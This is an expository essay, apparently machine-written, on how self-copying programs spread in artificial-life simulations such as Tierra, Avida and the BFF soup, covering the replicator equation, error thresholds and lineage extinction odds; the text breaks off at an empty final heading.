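# Replicator dynamics in simulated populations: why self-copying programs take over, and what that implies for AI design

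## Self-copying programs and the worlds they run in

Some researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike behavior in man-made systems, build small simulated worlds populated only by computer programs. The programs typically share one memory and take turns on one processor, and some of them copy themselves. In many of these worlds, once a self-copying program exists, it spreads until its copies and near-copies fill most of the memory, though nobody rewards it for spreading. The implications for AI systems, which are also programs, depend on what the simulated worlds are like, and they differ a good deal.

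Five of them come up again and again:

- In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed, on paper, a pattern that reproduces itself on a grid of simple cells.
- Core War is a game that the *Computer Recreations* column of Scientific American introduced in May 1984, in which two players each write a program and a simulator runs the two in one circular memory, one instruction of each in turn.
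- Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray presented in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), is a simulated computer that starts with a single self-copying program.
- Avida is a successor that Tierra inspired at Caltech in 1993, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, and it places each program in a cell of a grid.
- The BFF soup, which Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, built on a deliberately tiny programming language called Brainfuck, is a fixed number of short random programs that the simulator repeatedly pairs and runs together.

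### Instructions, memory and processor time

Tierra is the clearest example of such a world. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes its memory as a block with room for about 60,000 instructions. An instruction is one elementary operation, such as adding one to a number, copying an item from one address to another, or jumping to a different place in the code. Tierra's language has 32 instructions. A program is a string of instructions in the shared memory, so other programs can read it as data. Each program has its own virtual processor, which executes the instruction at its current position and moves on to the next. The simulator gives each program a small slice of real processor time in turn. Ray compares processor time to energy and memory to physical space.

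He wrote the first program, the 80-instruction "ancestor", by hand. It searches memory for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of that length. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the new copy its own processor. It then requests another block and repeats the copying indefinitely. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later copy takes 813, because the program measures itself only once.

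Self-copying programs depend a lot on what their world provides. Ray points out that almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so he designed a language that tolerates change better. Tierra's operating system hands out memory on request. Avida's instruction set includes ready-made operations for allocating space for an offspring, copying an instruction and splitting in two. BFF supplies less, but even there, two of the ten instructions copy a byte. People built these worlds to make copying easy, so they are limited evidence about programs in general.

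A mutation is a change in a program's code that its later copies can inherit. Ray's simulator flips about one random bit anywhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed, and it also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Avida sometimes writes a random instruction into the offspring in place of the one the parent read (Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami, 2014, *Is information a selectable trait?*). The experimenter can set these rates to zero. Even then, copies may differ from their parents, because some Avida programs have code that makes them miscopy themselves in the same way every time (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*).

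How a run begins also affects what it can show. A seeded run, the usual practice in Tierra and Avida, starts with a hand-written self-copying program. Ray seeded his world because he wanted to study how life diversifies rather than how it began. Avida's designers did so because they assumed that self-copying programs were too rare for a random process to find, according to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015). A run from random code, such as a BFF run, starts with arbitrary strings and no self-copier. A seeded run can show what happens once a self-copier exists, but not how likely one is to appear. A self-copier that appears may still die out before it spreads, so Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, measure its first appearance separately from its takeover of the soup.

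### What counts as a replicator

The biologist Richard Dawkins, who introduced the term, defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". This definition is broad enough to include a page on a photocopier, although the machine does all the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains his narrower category of "active" replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied. The definition used for simulations is close to this one. A replicator is a pattern, such as a program, that causes copies of itself to be made. A non-replicator is a program in the same population that makes no copies of itself, even if it performs useful calculations.

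A replicator causes its own copying only with outside help. Genes, for example, need elaborate molecular machinery to replicate. Similarly, *From Entropy to Information* (2015) notes that the strings of letters in Avida replicate only because a virtual processor executes them as instructions.

A replicator also doesn't need a goal or any wish to copy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that Tierra's programs "have no goals"; the simulator gives them time to run, and running the ancestor's instructions produces a copy. A simpler example comes from an earlier simulation by Walter Fontana, in which the "programs" are mathematical functions that take one another as input. One of them is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. When it receives a copy of itself, it outputs a third copy. This makes it a trivial replicator, even though nothing in it represents copying as an aim,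 or represents anything at all.

Von Neumann wanted to exclude trivial cases of self-replication. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, give the example of red dye in water: the color spreads everywhere, but nobody would call the dye a self-replicating organism. Von Neumann designed a machine on a grid of cells, where each cell has one of 29 states and changes state according to its neighbors. The machine carries a tape that describes it. It interprets the tape as instructions for building a new machine, and it also copies the tape without interpreting it and passes the copy to the offspring. This avoids an infinite regress, because the tape never has to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann devised this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA, which cells also both interpret and copy.

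His machine can also carry out any computation, but a world that supports general computation does not necessarily allow replicators. Cotler and colleagues prove this by constructing a grid world that can run any computation but cannot sustain nontrivial self-replication, because its computing elements halt whenever they meet each other or enter each other's territory. Whether a program can replicate therefore depends partly on the rules of its world.

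It can be hard to decide whether a string of code is a replicator, because copies are rarely perfect. The test that Knierim and colleagues use for BFF puts a 64-byte program next to random noise, runs the pair, takes whatever is now where the noise was, and puts that next to fresh noise. It repeats this for five generations in several parallel chains. If the final results agree closely enough (a score of at least 48 out of 64), the program counts as a replicator. Knierim and colleagues admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the test rightly requires that the offspring can itself copy.

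### When does selection occur?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for natural selection. In a later wording, which Godfrey-Smith (2007) discusses in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, there are three:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
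3. Differing reproduction: variants with different traits leave different numbers of offspring.

A population with a single replicator among non-replicators already meets the conditions for natural selection, because the programs differ in whether they copy themselves, the copies inherit that ability, and only the replicator and its descendants leave copies. A memory full of identical replicators doesn't meet these conditions, at least until a mutation introduces variation.

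Godfrey-Smith has a small example that exposes a gap in the third condition. Individuals of type A split in two every day, and individuals of type B split in two every two days. Each individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, so a simple count finds no difference between them. But A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of about 1.41. Starting from 100 of each, with no deaths and no limit on space, the arithmetic runs like this:

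| Day | Type A | Type B | B's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 20% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,200 | 3% |

This is why it is safer to define fitness as the rate at which a type leaves copies in a given environment. Mirmomeni and colleagues define it in nearly the same way for Avida, where a program that cannot produce offspring has a fitness of zero. Even a program that is very useful to its owner has zero fitness if it leaves no copies.

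The table also shows the difference between two meanings of "dominate". B's share of the population falls from a half to 3% over the ten days, but its absolute number rises 32-fold, so B has not been pushed out. If the world has room for only 200 programs and deletes programs at random to make space for newborns, the shares follow roughly the same path, but only about six Bs are left by day 10. This is displacement, a fall in the absolute number of one type because another takes its place. Takeover is the rise of one replicator, or a family of close variants, to most of the population, and it can happen with or without displacement.

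Selection does not require replicators. Godfrey-Smith argues that it is enough for parents and offspring to be more alike than randomly chosen members of different generations, which can be true even when no individual copies itself faithfully. Replicators are a special case, and probably the easiest one to simulate.

### Three meanings of "unconstrained"

People usually summarize the result by saying that self-copying programs take over when nothing constrains them. That condition could mean at least three things, and a world can meet it in one sense but not the others.

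Unlimited growth means that the total population can increase without a ceiling. Lewontin's original paper, *The Units of Selection* (1970), uses such a case to show that selection does not depend on scarcity. In its example, two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds undergo selection even while both multiply in more broth than they can use. Von Neumann's grid is infinite on paper, so it also has no ceiling, but every simulator that runs on a real computer has one. Tierra's memory is a fixed block, *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes Avida's world as a grid of fixed size, and a typical BFF soup holds 131,072 programs throughout a run.

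Open access means that any program may use shared processor time, and use or overwrite shared memory, without permission or giving anything in return. BFF has a strong form of open access, in which either of two programs running together may overwrite the other. Tierra has only partial open access. Every program receives processor time automatically and may read or even execute another's code, but Ray gave each program exclusive permission to write in its own block of memory. He wanted something like a cell membrane, because programs in Core War and similar simulations destroy each other on contact.

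A non-depleting resource is one that use does not diminish. In work on Avida, "unlimited resources" often means only this. Mirmomeni and colleagues describe the resources in their experiments as unlimited and explain that use does not deplete them, but they also cap the population at 400. A program there can collect as much of the resource as its calculations earn and still be replaced by another program's offspring. Processor time is slightly different because, although it never runs out, a time slice given to one program is not available to the others.

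If growth is unlimited, a fast replicator makes up a rising share of the population, but the number of non-replicators can stay the same. A replicator's spread eliminates a non-replicator only if the two compete for limited room or the replicator can overwrite it. The result in which one program wipes out the others therefore comes from worlds that limit room quite tightly but let programs overwrite each other.

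In evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when success depends on what others do, "replicator dynamics" refers to the replicator equation. The equation tracks the shares of a fixed list of types, and each type's share grows in proportion to the gap between its fitness and the population's average. The phrase is also used more loosely for whatever happens in a population of self-copiers, including the appearance of the first one and of new types through mutation. Most of the simulations are about replicator dynamics in this loose sense, and the equation describes only part of what happens in them.

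## How a rare self-copying program becomes the majority

If every copy of a program makes new copies at the same constant rate, a group of n copies grows by f × n per unit of time, where f is the program's fitness. The number of copies therefore rises exponentially. A non-replicator that nobody deletes has a fitness of zero, so its number stays constant.

The equation for shares takes two more steps. A population of N programs grows by φ × N per unit of time, where φ is the average fitness of all the programs in it. One type's share is x = n/N. The top of this fraction grows at the relative rate f and the bottom at the relative rate φ, so the share changes at the difference between them:

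dx/dt = x (f − φ)

This is the replicator equation, in which a type gains share only while its fitness is above the average. Game theorists usually let the fitness f depend on the current mix of types, but constant values are enough to explain takeover.

When we compare two types, the average fitness cancels out. If their fitnesses are f₁ and f₂, the ratio of their numbers grows in proportion to e^((f₁ − f₂)t), so only the difference matters. Given enough time, any advantage will make a rare type the majority. A type that starts at one in a million with an advantage of 0.01 per step needs about 1,380 steps to become as common as its competitor (ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, divided by 0.01). If exponentially growing types also depend on the same limited resource, the slower ones eventually disappear. Ecologists call this the exclusion principle. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential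 autocatalysts* (Sakref and Rivoire, 2023) points out that it holds however small the difference in growth rates is.

### One replicator among a million

Two hypothetical simulations each start with one replicator among 1,000,000 non-replicators, and every replicator makes one new copy of itself per step. In the first, memory is unlimited and the simulator deletes nothing. In the second, memory has room for only 1,000,001 programs, so after each round of copying the simulator deletes programs at random, regardless of type, until the population fits.

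| Step | Replicators, unlimited memory | Replicators' share, either world | Non-replicators left, unlimited memory | Non-replicators left, fixed memory (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 999,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51.2% | 1,000,000 | 488,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 930 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 1 |

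The share column is the same for both worlds because random deletion removes, on average, the same fraction of each type. The replicators pass half of the population at step 20 and 99.9% at step 30. With unlimited memory, all 1,000,000 non-replicators are still running as before at step 30, but the total population is about a thousand times larger. With fixed memory, only about 930 of them remain.

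The self-copying program takes over both with unlimited growth and with fixed memory, but it displaces other programs only when memory is fixed, because the form of open access there lets a new program take an occupied place. Copying doesn't use anything up in either world, so the example doesn't apply to resources that run out.

The chemist Peter Schuster shows in *Recycling and growth in early evolution and today* (2013) that selection on shares runs identically in growing, constant and shrinking populations, as long as the population doesn't die out, and that only exponential growth guarantees this. He uses water lilies that double every year to illustrate how late a takeover becomes visible. Three years before they cover a whole pond, they cover an eighth of it, and hardly anyone notices them. Similarly, the replicators in the table are only at 0.1% after ten steps, halfway through the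 time they take to reach a majority. A single copy needs only 17 doublings to fill a BFF soup of 131,072 programs.

### What selection does to averages

Often we want to know what happens to an average, such as the average length of the programs or the average number of useful calculations they perform. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1972, answers this for any numerical trait z. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it one generation at a time, as groundwork for a model of AI systems that design their successors:

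change in average z = Cov(f/φ, z) + average of (z′ − z)

In this version, f is the number of offspring a program leaves in the next generation, and z′ is the average trait value of those offspring. The covariance is positive if programs with a high z leave more offspring than others. The second term measures changes during copying, such as mutations, and weights each parent by its number of offspring.

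If copying is perfect, the second term is zero. Using fitness itself as the trait then gives a version of statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection: average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Since variance is never negative, average fitness never falls.

We can check this against the doubling example, where a replicator leaves two programs per step (itself and a copy) and a non-replicator leaves one (itself). At step 20 the average is 1.512 and the variance is 0.250, so the theorem predicts a rise of 0.165, which matches the average of 1.677 at step 21. The rise is 0.001 at step 10, when nearly all the programs are non-replicators, and about as small at step 30, because by then nearly all are replicators.

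A rise in average fitness doesn't mean that the programs are becoming more useful. Suppose that the million non-replicators all perform some useful calculation and the replicators don't. The covariance between usefulness and fitness is then negative, so average usefulness falls at every step even as average fitness rises. For example, the share of useful programs drops from 49% at step 20 to 32% at step 21.

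### When growth is not exponential

All of this assumes that each copy replicates independently. If copies interfere with each other or need each other, growth follows a different law and competition can end differently. Theorists usually write the growth rate as dn/dt = k × n^q, where n is the number of copies and k is a rate constant. Growth is exponential when q = 1, parabolic when q = 1/2, and hyperbolic when q = 2.

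The table shows how long a single replicator with k = 1 takes to reach a million copies, and what usually happens when several replicators compete. The times follow from the equation, and the outcomes come from *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013).

| Growth law | In proportion to | Time to 1,000,000 copies | Outcome among competing replicators |
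| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parabolic | square root of n | about 2,000 | "survival of everybody" |
| Exponential | n | 13.8 | survival of the fittest |
| Hyperbolic | square of n | just under 1 | "survival of the common" |

The parabolic case comes from chemistry. In 1986 Günter von Kiedrowski reported an experiment with short DNA strands that copy themselves without enzymes. A new copy tends to stick to a strand of its own kind, and paired strands cannot serve as templates. Pairs form at a rate proportional to the square of the number of free strands, and they separate at a rate proportional to the number of pairs. When these rates balance and most strands are in pairs, the number of free strands is proportional to the square root of the total. Only free strands make copies, so the population's growth rate is also proportional to the square root of the total.

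Around 1990, the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry worked out how parabolic growth affects selection. Each copy reproduces at the rate k/√n, where k is its type's rate constant and n is the number of copies of that type, so the rate falls as the type becomes common and rises as it becomes rare. If one type has twice the rate constant of another, their rates per copy are equal when the faster type is four times as numerous. The population therefore settles at 80% and 20%, whereas under exponential growth the slower type's share would go to zero. Karev and Koonin show that the final shares are proportional to the squares of the rate constants whether or not the total population is fixed, so in this case coexistence doesn't depend on unlimited growth.

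Under parabolic growth, the share of non-replicators still goes to zero because their rate constant is zero, but it falls much more slowly than under exponential growth. If one replicator's rate constant is ten times another's, the faster one still ends up with 99% of the population. This is effectively a takeover, even though the slower one survives.

#### How far does coexistence go?

Darwinian selection seems possible even under parabolic growth, although *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (2017) describes such growth as a special case in which selection does not occur. In the simple model, the per-capita growth rate k/√n goes to infinity as n goes to zero, so a vanishing type always recovers and nothing goes extinct. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) call this an artifact in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*. Their model tracks free and paired strands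 separately. A rare type has few partners to pair with, so it grows exponentially at a finite rate, and it can establish itself only if this rate exceeds the average growth rate of the population it enters. This is the same condition as in the replicator equation, f > φ.

Their model also allows an exponential type, whose free strands never pair with each other. Two exponential types can't coexist. In a simulated community of ten types, an exponential type with a growth rate of 2.0 permanently excluded the four types with lower growth rates when rare. Faster parabolic types could persist, but when the total population increased, the exponential type accounted for the whole increase. Kovács and colleagues expect that random fluctuations could then eliminate the remaining parabolic types, because their share of the total shrinks.

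Sakref and Rivoire's result seems to go the other way. In their model, both types grow by using up a resource that flows into a tank. An exponential type with a rate constant of 1 survives alone if the resource's concentration in the inflow is above 1. Next to a parabolic type with a rate constant of 2, it needs a concentration above 5, because the parabolic type otherwise draws the resource down too far for the exponential type to replace its losses. They also claim that an exponential type can never exclude a parabolic one, but they concede that this fails when parabolic growth turns exponential at low numbers, as it does in Kovács and colleagues' model. So the two papers are mostly compatible. The outcome seems to depend on how fast each type grows when it is rare and how scarce the resource is, not on the exponent alone.

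Chance also reduces coexistence. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, simulated ten types of RNA-like strands in populations of fixed size. An average of 87% of the types survived with 100,000 strands and a 2.8-fold gap between the fastest and slowest types, but only 26% survived with 1,000 strands and a 19-fold gap.

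Programs in Tierra should grow almost exponentially while there is free memory, at least if we count time in rounds of turns, because copies don't stick together and each has its own virtual processor and its own turn. Crowding is a more likely cause of slower, parabolic growth. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, simulated molecules on a grid where a new molecule needs an empty cell nearby. When copying was fast, the molecules formed one solid cluster that could grow only at its edge, and the edge of a flat cluster is proportional to the square root of its size. A grid of programs with the same rule would probably behave similarly. Crowding slows a takeover, but it doesn't necessarily protect other programs. Kovács and colleagues stress that slow growth preserves diversity only if each type inhibits itself more than it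 inhibits the others, and a cluster that runs out of empty cells blocks its neighbors just as much as itself.

#### When the common type wins

Hyperbolic growth occurs when two copies have to meet to make a third. Walter Fontana's identity function works roughly this way, because it needs a second copy of itself as input. A single copy can't multiply unless another function happens to produce a second one.

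The equation's solution is n(t) = n₀/(1 − n₀kt), where n₀ is the starting number and k is the rate constant. It reaches infinity at time 1/(n₀k), so of two types, the one with the larger n₀k gets there first, although real populations hit a limit before then. A newcomer with one copy would need a rate constant more than 1,000 times as high to beat an established type with 1,000 copies. Kamimura and Kaneko show that with a fixed total, either type can hold the whole population against a small invasion by the other, so a higher rate constant is not enough for a rare type to take over. The evidence for this is theoretical, at least in chemistry, where according to Sakref and Rivoire nobody has demonstrated hyperbolic growth experimentally.

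### Copying errors and the error threshold

Even an exponential replicator with the highest fitness around can fail to take over if it copies itself too inaccurately. The chemist Manfred Eigen analyzed this in 1971. Suppose the best type, the "master", copies itself A times as fast as its mutants, and a fraction Q of its copies is free of errors. Only those copies add to the master's own numbers, so its effective fitness is A × Q, while a mutant's fitness is 1. When the master is rare the population average is close to 1. By the replicator equation, the master can then gain share only if

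A × Q > 1, or Q > 1/A

This limit is the error threshold. Above it, in the simplest model, the master's share settles at (AQ − 1)/(A − 1).

For a numerical example, take a program of 80 instructions, the length of Tierra's ancestor, that copies itself twice as fast as its mutants. It needs Q to be above one half. If each instruction has the same independent chance of a copying error:

- At an error rate of 0.1% per instruction, 92% of copies are perfect and the master holds 85% of the population.
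- At 0.5%, 67% of copies are perfect and the master holds 34%.
- At 1%, only 45% of copies are perfect, and the master disappears.

For an 80-instruction program with A = 2, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.86%. Doubling the program's length halves the threshold to 0.43%, so the threshold limits how much information a replicator can maintain. Increasing the advantage fivefold, to A = 10, raises the 80-instruction program's threshold only about threefold, to 2.8%. Ray's setting for Tierra, at most about 0.1%, is well below all of these limits.

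Below the threshold, the population is a master surrounded by a cloud of its mutants, which biologists call a quasispecies. The definition of takeover therefore has to include families of close variants. At an error rate of 0.5%, the master in the example is a minority, though its family may well fill the memory. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, distinguish crossing the threshold, where mutants replace the favored type, from extinction, where lethal mutations kill off the whole population.

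The distinction matters for programs because random changes often break them. Eigen's simplest model has no lethal mutants, an assumption that Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, calls unrealistic. Wilke also denied that a threshold can occur when lethal mutants exist, but *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* (2007) argues that it can. His position is easy to understand if every mutant is dead, because no mutant can then outgrow the master and too many errors lead to extinction. In most programming languages for simulated worlds, probably some mutants are lethal and others are not.

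The sharp threshold depends on other simplifications too. Paczkó and colleagues show that it disappears if mutants can mutate back into the master. It also disappears under parabolic growth, but that result is somewhat suspect because it assumes that a type's growth rate becomes infinite as the type vanishes. Their simulations of finite populations are more informative. With ten-letter strands, an average of 65% of the types survived at an error rate of 1% per letter, compared with 16% at an error rate of 15%.

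### Survival of the flattest

Mutations damage some replicators more than others, and this can change which of two replicators takes over. For example, a fast program might make 1.5 copies per unit of time, but an error in any of its 80 instructions kills the copy. A slower program makes 1 copy per unit of time, and only 20 of its instructions are vital. At an error rate of 0.1% per instruction, the fast program produces 1.38 working copies per unit of time and the slow one 0.98. At 1%, the fast program produces 0.67 and the slow one 0.82, so the slow one takes over. The two programs produce working copies equally fast at an error rate of about 0.67%.

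*Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (2005) describes a 2001 experiment in Avida by Claus Wilke and colleagues. They evolved pairs of programs from a common ancestor, one adapted to a high mutation rate and the other to a low one. The program adapted to the high rate copied itself more slowly, but when the team had each pair compete at various mutation rates, it won once the rate was high enough. They called this effect "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing fitness as height in a landscape. Mutations soon move the offspring of a program on a tall, narrow peak to lower ground, while most offspring of a program on a lower plateau stay at the same height.

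This result comes from a population with limited space, since Avida's programs compete for the cells of a fixed grid. It has held up in some other systems. According to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (2019), researchers later extended the experiments to phages, viruses that infect bacteria. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024), lethal mutations became rarer during a simulation with a high mutation rate, which suggests that the networks evolved toward genomes that mutations harm less.

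But flat types seem to win only when the mutation rate is nearly high enough to destroy the faster type. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* (2014) reports competitions between flat and steep populations of simulated replicators that copied at comparable overall rates. The steep populations won quickly in every pairing except one, in which the steep population was already very close to its error threshold.

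Despite its name, survival of the flattest is consistent with survival of the fittest. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (2011) argues that robustness to mutation is a component of fitness, just like copying speed. This seems right, because a broken copy shouldn't count toward fitness. At an error rate of 1%, the slower program in the example above has the higher fitness.

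### Dying out while rare

The equations so far treat the number of copies as continuous and assume that it always follows the average. But a new replicator begins as a single program, and by chance another program may overwrite it, or the simulator may delete it, before it has copied itself.

The doubling example understates this risk. Only replicators produce newborns in the fixed memory, so the simulator deletes just one program after the first doubling, and the chance that it deletes one of the two replicators is two in a million. The risk is higher if the newcomer enters a world full of established replicators, whose newborns constantly replace other programs, or one where programs often overwrite each other.

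In 1922, Fisher realized that while the carriers of a new mutation are very rare, one can study them in isolation from the rest of the population, as *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains. Each carrier leaves a random number of offspring, and each of those does the same. Mathematicians call this a branching process. The average number of direct copies that one copy leaves is the reproduction number, R. A lineage dies out if R is below 1 and can grow if R is above 1, though even then it may die out.

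To find the chance q that a lineage starting from one copy dies out, note that this happens only if the lineages of all its direct copies die out. If the number of direct copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events, this gives q = e^(R(q − 1)). The solutions are sobering for small advantages:

| R | Chance that the lineage survives |
| --- | --- |
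| 1.01 | 2% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

A replicator with R = 1.01 thus fails 98 times out of 100. For a small advantage s = R − 1, *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a rule of thumb that the chance of taking over is about 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (2026) treats this rule as the limit for very small s. For larger s, the rule overestimates the chance, giving 20% instead of 18% at R = 1.1.

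A lineage is less likely to survive when the number of copies varies more from program to program, even if the average is the same. Suppose copying and deletion both happen at random moments, and each program is twice as likely to copy itself next as to be deleted. The average number of copies per program, R, is again 2, but many programs are deleted before copying themselves, while a few make many copies. The lineage dies out if its founder is deleted first (a chance of 1/3), or if the founder copies itself first (2/3) and the lineages of both resulting programs then die out. The chance of extinction, q, therefore satisfies q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², which gives q = 1/2. The chance of survival is 50% instead of 80%.

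A lineage's risk of dying out falls quickly as it grows, because the descendants of every copy would have to die out independently. With R = 1.1, a single copy's lineage has an 82% chance of dying out. The chance is 14% for ten copies and less than one in 10,000 for fifty. From then on, the smooth curves of the replicator equation approximate the lineage's growth well.

Self-copying programs can also arise more than once. If programs with R = 1.01 keep appearing independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the first fifty starts a lineage that survives. In a world that starts from random code, a takeover therefore depends on both how often self-copying programs appear and how well they copy.

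## How self-copying programs arise from random code

Self-copying programs can appear in random code without anyone writing the first one. The most thoroughly studied example is the BFF soup of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, which begins with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. It has no fitness function, meaning no rule that scores programs and favors high scorers.

### One epoch in the BFF soup

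A byte has 256 possible values. In BFF, ten of these are instructions, and the processor skips over the rest, so a random program contains only two or three instructions on average. The instructions act on the program's own bytes through two movable markers called heads:

- Four instructions move one of the heads one byte to the left or right.
- Two instructions raise or lower the byte under the first head by one.
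- Two instructions copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, one in each direction.
- Two brackets form a loop, which repeats until the byte under the first head is zero.

In each epoch, the simulator does the following:

1. It draws random pairs of programs from the soup.
2. It joins the two programs in each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the string from the first byte until the program ends, reaches a bracket without a partner, or has read 8,192 characters.
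4. It cuts the string in half and puts both halves back into the soup, with whatever changes they have made to themselves and each other.

By default, the simulator also mutates random bytes at a rate of 0.024%. A program can leave a copy only by overwriting its partner, so all of the evidence from BFF comes from a system where programs can write to each other's code.

One replicator that emerged in these runs uses the loop `[{.>]`. Each pass moves the second head one byte left, copies the byte under the first head to the second head's position, and moves the first head one byte right. Both heads start at the first byte of the joined string, so the second head's first move wraps it around to the far end. The program therefore writes its first byte into the last position of its partner, its second byte into the second-to-last position, and so on. This produces a mirror image of the program,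 which is a working copy only because the program is a palindrome.

### How often replicators take over

In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had no reliable way to recognize a single replicator, so they looked for takeovers instead. A soup full of near-copies compresses far better than random noise, so they could detect a takeover with an ordinary compression program. They ran each of four setups 1,000 times:

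| Start | Mutation | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.024% | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random | none | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random | 0.024% | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 0.024% | 128 | 22% |

The two short setups suggest that very few soups contain a replicator from the start. If a replicator present at the start takes over in 22% of runs, three takeovers in 1,000 runs imply that only about 14 of the soups began with one. Even this estimate is probably too high, because some replicators may have arisen during the 128 epochs. The estimate also assumes that random replicators copy as well as the hand-written one.

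Replicators took over slightly more often in runs without mutation than in runs with it, which rules out mutation as the explanation. The runs without mutation also used a fixed sequence of pairings, so nothing random entered the soup after the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that replicators arise mostly through self-modification, as programs rewrite themselves and their partners while they run.

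In one run, they also gave each of the 8 million bytes in the soup a unique tag that moved with it whenever a program copied it, which let them trace the first replicator to a single interaction in epoch 2,354. The tags also showed that plenty of copying happens before any program copies itself. In a soup without a takeover, the number of different tags gradually fell from 8 million to about 3 million, because stray copy instructions kept writing one byte over another. Interactions therefore steadily change which bytes the soup contains, rather than leaving it as a pool of random strings until a replicator appears by luck.

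### Is interaction better than chance?

These experiments show that interaction is enough to produce replicators, but they don't compare it with other ways of finding them. Knierim and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original paper, made this comparison in 2026. They used the replicator test described earlier to count how many programs a process goes through before the first replicator appears, whether or not that replicator spreads.

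BFF needed about 2.5 million interactions on average. Each interaction changes up to two programs, so they counted this as 5 million programs tested. They then replaced the interactions with random changes to isolated programs. In one version, every program was completely new. In the others, each byte had only a small chance of changing before the next test. They drew the new bytes from four different mixes:

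- Uniform: all 256 values are equally likely.
- BFF's own mix: values are as frequent as among the bytes that BFF programs write shortly before a takeover.
- Coin flip: half of the bytes are instructions and half are not.
- Coin flip plus 64: the same, but the value 64 counts as an instruction, because it helps the two heads start exactly one program length apart.

The table gives the average number of programs tested per replicator found, in millions. BFF's figure on the same scale is 5.

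| Mix of bytes | All bytes new | 1 in 50 changed | 1 in 100 changed | 1 in 200 changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 29 | 200 | 440 | 950 |
| BFF's own mix | 1.7 | 10 | 19 | 35 |
| Coin flip | 0.45 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| Coin flip plus 64 | 0.094 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.9 |

BFF needs about a sixth as many programs as fresh uniform sampling. Slow mutation is arguably a fairer comparison, because BFF interactions change only 1% to 2% of the bytes until a takeover is under way. At those rates, uniform mutation needs 40 to 90 times as many programs as BFF. But the coin flip needs fewer programs than BFF in all but the slowest version, and the coin flip plus 64 needs fewer in every version. With completely new programs, the coin flip plus 64 needs only 94,000, about one fiftieth of BFF's 5 million.

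Most of BFF's advantage over uniform mutation seems to come from its mix of bytes. When Knierim and colleagues kept mutation slow but drew new bytes from BFF's mix, the search became about 20 times faster and needed only two to four times as many programs as BFF. This suggests that interaction helps mainly by making useful bytes more common, and only slightly by putting them in a useful order. This split is rough because they recorded the mix shortly before takeovers, when replicators may already have been filling the soup with their own bytes.

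The original explanation still holds for BFF. With mutation turned off, nothing except interaction changes the programs, so interaction must produce the replicators that weren't there at the start. But replicators can also be found without interaction, which Knierim and colleagues now describe as "not an unusually powerful search operator". In BFF's favor, it enriches the soup with instructions by itself, whereas a person had to choose the coin flip between instructions and other bytes, though that choice takes almost no knowledge of how a replicator works.

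Programs must still interact for a replicator to take over, because isolated programs cannot overwrite each other. In other experiments in the same paper, restricting how programs combine copied pieces prevented takeovers but not the first appearance of a replicator.

The numbers from the two papers are hard to combine. In a soup of 131,072 programs, 2.5 million interactions take about 38 epochs, yet most of the 2024 runs had no takeover even after 16,000 epochs. One likely reason is that many replicators die out before they spread. Another is that Knierim and colleagues mainly used a dialect of BFF that automatically moves the read head forward after each copy, which should make a copying loop shorter and easier to find. They report very similar results in other dialects, but the absolute counts for the original language may well be higher.

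### What makes a replicator likely?

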